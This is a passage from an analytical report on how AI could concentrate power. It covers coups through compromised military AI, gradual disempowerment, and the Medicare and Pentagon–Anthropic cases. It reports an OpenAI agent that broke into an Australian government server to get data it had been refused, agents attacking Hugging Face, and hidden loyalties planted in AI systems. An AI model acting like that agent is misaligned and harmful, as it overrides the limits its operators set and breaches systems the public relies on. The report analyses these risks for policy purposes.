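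The report also advises armies to buy from several suppliers. How much this helps depends on what the other suppliers' machines do during a coup. Suppose a plotter has an independent 10% chance of planting a hidden loyalty in each supplier's systems.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that the plotter controls at least one | Chance that the plotter controls all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
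| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

If a plotter needs all the machines to stage a coup, an army with five suppliers is far safer than an army with one. But five equal suppliers would each provide a fifth of the force, and Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough if the rest stood by. In that case, adding suppliers makes a successful coup more likely, because the plotter needs to compromise only one of them. Forethought assumes that one compromised supplier would be too weak to take over, which is true only if the other machines, or human soldiers, resist. Several suppliers also provide little protection if they all build their systems with the same company's AI.

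### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Someone with no soldiers might gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects training costs to drive some companies out of the race, and thinks the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. Fewer employees inside that company would need access to the best models as AI took over their work. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use to save time, and a head of state could demand the same for national security.

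Someone with a stronger AI than their opponents could ask it how to win elections, divide those opponents and find gaps in the constitution. They could also hack into an automated army. If one company's AI had designed most of the army's machines, the machines might share flaws that let an attacker disable some and take over others. A company with robot factories might build its own weapons in secret. A private army is harder to hide today because it needs thousands of people, any of whom might reveal it.

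A few people already decide who gets access to dangerous AI abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at hacking, but gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access so they could repair their own systems. This was probably wise, since a public release would have helped attackers too, but it meant that a private company decided which organisations could prepare first.

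Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities with several trusted groups instead of restricting them to one or releasing them to everyone. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Strategic advice would go to a much wider group, including employees, auditors and members of all the main political parties. The remaining danger is theft, because each added group is another place where somebody could steal the model.

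Institutions that check the government would need a share of the compute as well as access to the same AI models. If a parliamentary committee could run a hundred copies of a model and the government could run a million, the government would still have an enormous advantage. Today, legislators rarely have as many researchers as the executive, but they can at least call on outside experts who don't work for it.

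A leader determined to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards first. The report acknowledges this but argues that they would probably still help. Some, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, can't be changed without another party's consent. Other powerful people would object to losing their share of control. And many would-be dictators may be opportunists who would never seek a chance to seize power but might take one that arose. That is a reason to have the safeguards in place before anyone knows who would benefit from removing them.

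### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. As AI became better and cheaper than people at one task after another, companies and governments that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't.

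A company that replaced its staff with AI could undercut competitors that kept theirs. Workers would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies produced. The state would collect less tax from workers and more from companies that own AI, so it would have less reason to educate people or worry about strikes, especially if it had automated its offices and police. AI systems could also produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship. In the past, a movement whose way of life ruined its followers tended to lose the workers and soldiers it needed to survive, but one staffed by machines could keep growing even if it was bad for everyone who joined.

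Each of these changes would weaken a remedy for the others. Today, if a company mistreats people, voters can ask the state to regulate it. If the state mistreats them, workers can strike and newspapers can expose it. But a state that depended on AI companies for its revenue would be reluctant to regulate them, strikes would no longer hurt it, and the same companies' AI might write the newspapers. Readers who never saw a good argument against handing more decisions to AI might vote to do so.

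*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that gradual accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote for a ban, block the construction of data centres or attack them. If they acted while the economy still needed some of them, they could slow or stop the process.

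In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson doubts the scenario for a different reason. He accepts that most people might lose power but can't see how those at the top would. A few governments and companies would control the leading AI systems. If the systems were honest and obedient, they would warn their owners before competition destroyed them, and the owners would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues its own aims.

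Defenders of the gradual argument reply that people can keep a title after losing its power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king does not set the taxes or decide how to spend them. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts might end up in the same position. But this comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war before Parliament's supporters executed him in 1649, and James II fled after an invasion in 1688. A president or chief executive who noticed they were losing power would probably fight too, and would have AI to help.

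It also matters whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might gradually come to approve decisions they don't understand. If it served the president personally, the republic would be close to the dictatorship that Forethought describes. The most plausible danger may combine the two accounts, where competition first deprives most people of their leverage and a small group then finds that nobody can stop it.

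Davidson describes a version in which even the people at the top lose out. About 20 companies and several blocs of countries compete, and AI with slightly wrong aims sells better than honest AI. People who profit from it persuade themselves that its aims are worthwhile, and the few who object invest less and lose ground. He finds this version more convincing than he had expected, but he would postpone most work on it because it would unfold slowly and people could respond with better AI. People would understand the problem better each year they waited, but they would also have less power to make anyone fix it, a drawback not addressed in his notes.

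### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income without most of their citizens' work. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy called them "rentier states", because they live on payments from abroad, mainly for oil. Such a government can grow without taxing its people. Mahdavy observed that this makes it more independent of them and better able to buy off pressure groups or coerce dissidents. Later scholars summarized the idea as "no representation without taxation". A country whose government lived on taxes from a few AI companies might develop similarly.

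Most published research finds that oil harms democracy, but there are important exceptions. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada industrialised partly on resource revenues and remained democratic. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have tended to become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic.

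Smith and Waldner argue that if oil brings a political curse at all, it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They attribute much of the difference between regions to each country's institutions and political alliances, which were not simply products of oil. Norway fits this explanation, since it had an elected parliament and universal suffrage long before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money. An AI boom in an established democracy might go the same way, but AI, unlike oil, could also replace the officials and guards a parliament relies on.

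The fall of the Iranian monarchy shows how much even an oil state has depended on people. The Shah had enormous revenues, but he did not rule "through, or in alliance with, any independent social class", as the sociologist Theda Skocpol put it (quoted by Smith and Waldner). In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. With automated oil fields and an automated army, he might have survived the strike and the loss of the army's support. A ruler with AI could therefore probably do more than the comparison with oil states suggests, even though easy money leads to tyranny less often than the comparison implies.

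### Votes, property and pensions

People could still have rights and incomes after employers stopped needing them. Those incomes would not be hard to fund if AI made the economy much larger. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. AI then triples output to 300 and eliminates wages, so the owners receive everything. A 20% tax on their income would raise 60, enough to pay every former worker as much as before. The owners would have 240 left, six times their previous income.

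Some people would not need the tax. Davidson points out that anyone with savings would own part of the economy and could have AI invest the money well. But most people own little, and the richest tenth of American households hold the great majority of the country's shares. In 2025, most Americans also had no legal way to invest directly in OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company sold shares to the public.

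Property rights depend on the government that enforces them. A worker who loses all her savings to a corrupt government can still earn a living next month, but someone who lives on dividends or a state payment can't. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but today the state has a reason to restrain itself, because it needs people to keep working and investing. Without that reason, owners would depend on the state's goodwill, its laws or their own ability to resist.

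Elections could give the powerful a different reason to serve people whose labour they do not need. A politician may still need those people's votes to defeat a rival. As long as the powerful are divided and would all rather face an election than a war, they have to offer voters something. This is the best reason to expect political rights to outlast jobs, and many pensioners already benefit from it. The deliberate route to power matters so much because, if one leader had an army that would ignore the election result, the other politicians would have no reason to compete for votes.

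AI could help people use the rights they kept. Davidson suggests that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could solve many problems of oversight. It could read every bill and contract, flag a new rule that would cut its user's pension, and find a million other people with the same complaint. Well-organised lobbies would then lose one of their main advantages, which is that ordinary people don't have time to follow what governments do.

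The user would need to be able to trust the representative. If the company that made it also supplied the government, the company could train it to play down bad news or could switch it off at a critical moment. Independent suppliers and open-weight models would make that harder. A representative also can't create bargaining power by itself. A lawyer can negotiate a better deal for a worker whose employer needs her, but if the employer doesn't need her, the lawyer must have a law to appeal to and a court that can enforce it.

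### What jobs, wages and taxes show so far

In late 2026 governments and companies still needed people. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect of AI on employment. If the executives meant output per worker when they forecast productivity, their forecasts for the next three years imply about 0.6% fewer workers, a much smaller share than change jobs in an ordinary year.

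Earlier studies of actual workers reached different conclusions about whether AI had begun to affect employment. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations, and wages had changed little.

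These results are compatible, because companies may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, and the average for all workers would then change very little at first. The American study does not prove that AI caused the whole decline, because hiring in the same occupations may also have been falling back after a surge during the pandemic. Both studies also used data from before the AI agents of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how those agents will affect employment.

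Tax records are a more direct measure of how much a government depends on its people's work. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, while corporate income tax brought in roughly a tenth. Some of the individual tax falls on investments, but most of the money comes from people's earnings, so the federal government was far from relying on taxes from AI companies. If wages shrank, Congress would have to find the money elsewhere, and its choice would affect whether the government came to depend on a few large companies or on a broad population of owners.

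These figures would give little warning of a coup. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, less than 1% of the number of Americans with jobs, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to overthrow a government. An army could replace a few battalions with machines without visibly changing the unemployment rate.

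## Can governments control the companies that own the AI workforce?

In late 2026 governments still had soldiers, police and courts, and AI companies had none of these. But to control a company, a government also has to find out what the company is running, set limits, enforce them and, if that fails, stop the company's operations or take them over. Governments have legal powers to do all four, but they have rarely used them on AI companies.

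### Finding out what a company is running

The European Union has some of the broadest powers to demand information. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, ask for the source code, and test a model itself or through independent experts. But the act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so the Commission might have had little power over them.

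In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make AI developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some states now have their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. The law defines critical incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and catastrophic dangers, so an agent could break into a government website without the company having to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 will also require audits, but only from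 2028.

Audits also need auditors the public can trust, and two California bills from 2025 addressed this. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Private certifiers could hire experts faster than a government can, but a developer would probably choose the most lenient one, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around for favourable credit ratings.

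Investigators can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, and congressional committees can subpoena executives. But investigators have to know what to ask about, and in Australia the government didn't know that anything had happened.

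### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent the routine task of finding out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

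Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, though it was already early morning on 19 June in Australia, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports. The rest of the timeline comes from emails that the government later gave to parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and staff needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

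OpenAI took about 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the top of the government. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have removed about 26 of those 92 days. It would not have shortened the first 54, because companies can't report a break-in before they notice it.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the break-in if the company had not sent its email. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, but had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information. He also said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian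 federal and state websites.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the incident minor. It did little harm, but he could only know that because OpenAI had told him what the agent read.

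On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans a regulator that can test AI models and impose large penalties. Several reports, including Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), presented this as a crackdown, but some of the commitments are less firm. For example, the recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong. Legislation is due in 2027.

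The government is also considering a new crime of "failure to prevent". Hacking laws usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI did. Under a failure-to-prevent law, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the crime, and the company could defend itself by showing it had taken proper precautions. Australia has had an offence of this kind for foreign bribery since 2024. This kind of offence suits AI agents well, because a company's precautions leave records, which makes them easier to establish than an agent's intentions.

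### Setting limits

The European Commission can order a company to make a general-purpose model safer, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while New York's would be $3 million, or about half an hour's revenue. New York's fine would do little to deter such a company if it expected to gain a few weeks on a rival by breaking the rules.

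A large fine may arrive too late to change a company's behaviour. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened against an AI company in August 2026 would lead to a fine in August 2028.

Voluntary limits can come much sooner. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Under the accord, companies could bring in auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them. A public promise can also have some legal effect, since the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. But a company could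 leave the accord when it is under pressure from a competitor, which is when the limits would matter most.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government's hardest attempt to make an AI company obey was over the company's limits on how the government could use its AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance with those terms in place. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Most of the account below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

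| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he will label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses. |
| 27 February | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company, but requires it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. |
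| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal designation. The same morning, a senior Pentagon official emails Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California rules for Anthropic at an early stage. |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the designation. |
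| 27 August | Lin gives her final ruling, for Anthropic on almost every claim. |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one. |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |

The courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had used two laws. Lin considered the one that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a national security system. She found that Anthropic was not an adversary. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or switch it off. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it.

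Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law before the D.C. Circuit covers the danger from "any person". The two judges in the majority decided that the danger need not be malicious. Anthropic had trained the model, and the training might make it refuse a task in the middle of an operation, so people could die. They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

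Both courts considered an incident in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at a health agency. The majority thought it showed that Claude might refuse when it mattered. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The majority was right that a model's maker cannot promise how it will behave in every situation, but this applies to every supplier. Lin noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

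Lin's ruling lifted the government-wide ban, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic argued in its petition that the D.C. decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court probably will rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

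If the decision stands, it could affect companies that have no dispute with the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the Pentagon could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants. The decision could also discourage suppliers from training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, a safeguard that Forethought recommends. The majority worried about models that might refuse orders, and a supplier could lose its contracts for building one.

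### Who should decide what the army may do with AI?

The Pentagon argued that the limits should come from the law and the elected president, not from what Hegseth called "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had once suggested the military call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, that was a bad idea, since an officer cannot wait on the phone during an attack.

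Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that it knew how its model failed, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, a government that lawfully bought a million people's location records could have AI agents work out where each person worked, worshipped and slept. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

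The Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier, which Lin called undisputed. Its claim to set the limits is stronger in principle, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But "all lawful uses" sets no limits beyond the law, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms were a weak substitute for legislation because the company could not see whether the Pentagon was breaking them, could not enforce them, and could have dropped them at any time to keep the contract. Congress could set limits that neither side could change alone, but by December it had not settled the question.

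### Stopping a company or taking it over

Governments have already stopped AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy but not elsewhere. It restored the service four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used people's data and giving them a way to object. A country that doesn't host a company's servers can block the service within its borders, but it can't stop the company's agents from running elsewhere. Australia could not have switched off the agent that broke into the Medicare website, even if it had noticed the agent at the time.

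The countries that host data centres have much more power, because data centres are large, fixed buildings that need land, planning permission and as much electricity as a town or even a city. Ireland in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin to the grid for several years from 2021, and a Texas law of 2025 provides for cutting off electricity to large new ones in a grid emergency. Both places were worried about their electricity supply, not AI, but a government could use the same means to stop an AI workforce.

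Taking over a company is harder. President Wilson took control of the American railways in December 1917, and the government ran them until 1920. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them, and the owners got them back. A president would therefore need a law that allowed the seizure of an AI company. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but didn't, so no court had to decide whether the act could force Anthropic to sell Claude without its usual conditions.

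The government would also have to run what it had seized. In 1917 the railway workers stayed in their jobs, but researchers at an AI company could easily find work elsewhere. Without them, the government could keep running the existing models, but it might struggle to fix a fault or train a successor. If the company had already put copies of its models in data centres abroad, American police could not shut down those copies.

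### Can the law keep up?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years after proposing it. Courts are faster, but still slow compared with AI. Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit over whether the Pentagon could exclude it as a supplier began on 9 March and was unresolved on 18 November. If AI agents' time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, the rate METR reported in January, they grew about sevenfold over that period.

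Attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly discovered software flaw and now take about 10 hours, according to Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke. At that speed, they could have exploited the flaw in the Medicare website long before Services Australia opened OpenAI's email.

A government can respond to a new danger without passing a law if an agency already has the power to act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines crash that was the model's second in five months. An AI regulator with similar powers could order a company to switch off a dangerous AI model the same day. But the FAA had approved the 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. Emergency powers help only if a regulator understands the technology well enough to know when to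 use them.

### Experts and AI on the government's side

Several governments now employ their own AI testers. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the team that became the AI Security Institute, whose cyber tests other governments and the press now follow closely. The institute can test models before release largely because companies choose to let it. Most of its tests measure what a model can do, so they don't show what thousands of copies have recently done inside a company.

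Finding that out is expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its records for misbehaving agents. Britain's £100 million would pay for about eight months of such a search at one company.

Tax inspectors avoid this problem by examining a small sample of returns, but sampling works badly for rare events. If a regulator checks 3,000 of a company's agent runs at random and finds no break-ins, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 involved one. But if the company had a billion runs, almost a million of them could still have involved break-ins. The regulator would therefore need AI systems that can search all the records, and a legal right to see them.

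The regulator would then have to decide whose AI to use, since a model made by the company under investigation might favour the company. It could use a rival's model or run an open-weight model on its own chips, though either might be less capable than the agents it was investigating. Whichever model it chose, it could first plant records of known misbehaviour and check whether the model reported them.

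AI would not have solved all of Services Australia's problems. An agent could have read OpenAI's email within seconds and tested the flaw before dawn. But after its staff confirmed the flaw, the government took another four days to tell the prime minister's office. Somebody had to recognise that a routine security tip also reported the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system.

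### Who depends on whom?

Both cases support the view that states still have more power than the companies. Anthropic went to court instead of defying the Pentagon, and OpenAI sent a senior executive from the United States to answer Australian legislators' questions. Police can enter the companies' buildings, and courts can freeze their bank accounts and send their employees to prison. An AI workforce does not change this as long as a company's agents cannot defend its data centres against the state.

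The same cases show how much governments rely on these companies. When Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security, Claude was the only large language model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and he required the company to keep supplying it for months. In April, while the dispute was still in court, Anthropic offered Mythos to government agencies. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. Lin took this as evidence that the government never really believed Anthropic was a saboteur. It also suggests that officials found it hard to stop using a leading AI company's products, even after the president had ordered them to.

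Competition limited that dependence, since the Pentagon had signed up eight other companies by May. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he had "many other vendors to choose from", as he told the company. If one company pulled far ahead, the government would lose much more by cutting it off, and the company could bargain much harder. Australia is already in a weaker position, since it relies on foreign companies for the most capable AI and, in the Medicare case, relied on them to learn that something had gone wrong.

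Governments will become more dependent on these companies if they replace their own staff with AI agents. Suppose a tax office hands the work of 10,000 clerks to one company's agents. In the first month it could still dismiss the agents and call the clerks back. Five years later the clerks would have other jobs, and few people would remember how the work was done. Shutting down the company would also shut down tax collection, so the government would be afraid to use its legal powers over the company, even though it had kept them all.

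A government can reduce this danger by keeping a working copy of the AI on chips that the supplier does not control. The Pentagon already had some of this protection, because Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was using. But after a year or two, an army or a tax office would want a newer model, and it would have to get it from one of the same few companies.

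## Can rival states and coalitions catch up, bargain or resist?

Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. Australia could question an OpenAI executive, but it could not inspect the company's data centres or make it slow down. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for Asterisk magazine, Anton Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer. He argues that people in these countries have more to fear than Americans do, even if the AI is safe and does what its makers intend, because Americans can at least elect a government that taxes or restrains the companies.

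A country that falls behind can try to catch up, bargain using something the leader needs, threaten to sabotage the leader's AI, or negotiate limits on it. It has reason to start early, because in RAND's simulations, measures that began when the leader was already five times as rich rarely stopped a lead that came from an intelligence explosion.

### How far behind are the followers?

The cheapest way to catch up is to download an open-weight model. In 2026 the best ones came from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so how far these models lag roughly indicates both China's position and what any country with enough chips could run. Epoch AI found in May that they had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

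How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies with the skill tested. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it, but on simulated company networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

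| Skill and tester | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

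AISI and Epoch use different hacking tests, so the last row doesn't show that the gap was growing again. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test, put Moonshot's newest model well below the latest frontier models, an early discouraging sign for developers trying to catch up.

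All these figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. They measure how long ago a closed model did as well as an open one does now, which is a poor guide to how good the best closed model has since become. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, had matched a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

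As progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months also leaves a follower further behind in capability. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 89 days, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about two-fifths as long as the leader can. If that length doubled every month, the model could handle tasks only one-sixteenth as long.

For some purposes an older model is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each. A country with that ability could do real harm to a stronger rival. But Leicht points out that AI systems compete directly with each other in hacking, cyber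 defence and financial trading, so how good a model has to be depends on how good the opponent's is.

Developers could also stop releasing good open models. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are moving away from publishing theirs, and that the cost of chips will put followers further behind. Followers have also learned a great deal by training on the output of the leaders' models. A leader that kept its best AI for its own use would deny them this, and would have the most reason to do so once it was far ahead.

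### The same model with fewer chips

A downloaded model is of limited use without the chips to run many copies. Epoch's figures imply that China had just under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million and the five largest American developers together about 6 million. Cheaper models make up some of the difference. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking exercises cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, so the same money would buy nearly twice as many attempts.

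China cannot easily make the missing chips. CFR, an American think tank that wants to keep US export controls, generously assumed that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would make 4 million AI chips in 2027. Even then, Huawei would supply only 2% as much computing power as Nvidia that year, down from 5% in 2025, because its chips are much weaker and Nvidia's output is growing. Huawei's manufacturer can't move to a more advanced process because the United States and its allies block sales of the equipment. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips have many defects and are scattered among different developers. This seriously hinders training a large model, which needs thousands of chips to work together, but it matters less for running agents, which can work at separate sites.

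The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It allowed H20 sales again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. China also held up imports of a better chip, the H200. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that Nvidia had built about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then stopped while it waited for Beijing's approval. Beijing probably wants to protect Huawei's sales, even if that means having fewer AI workers for now.

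Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch reached this figure from two directions:

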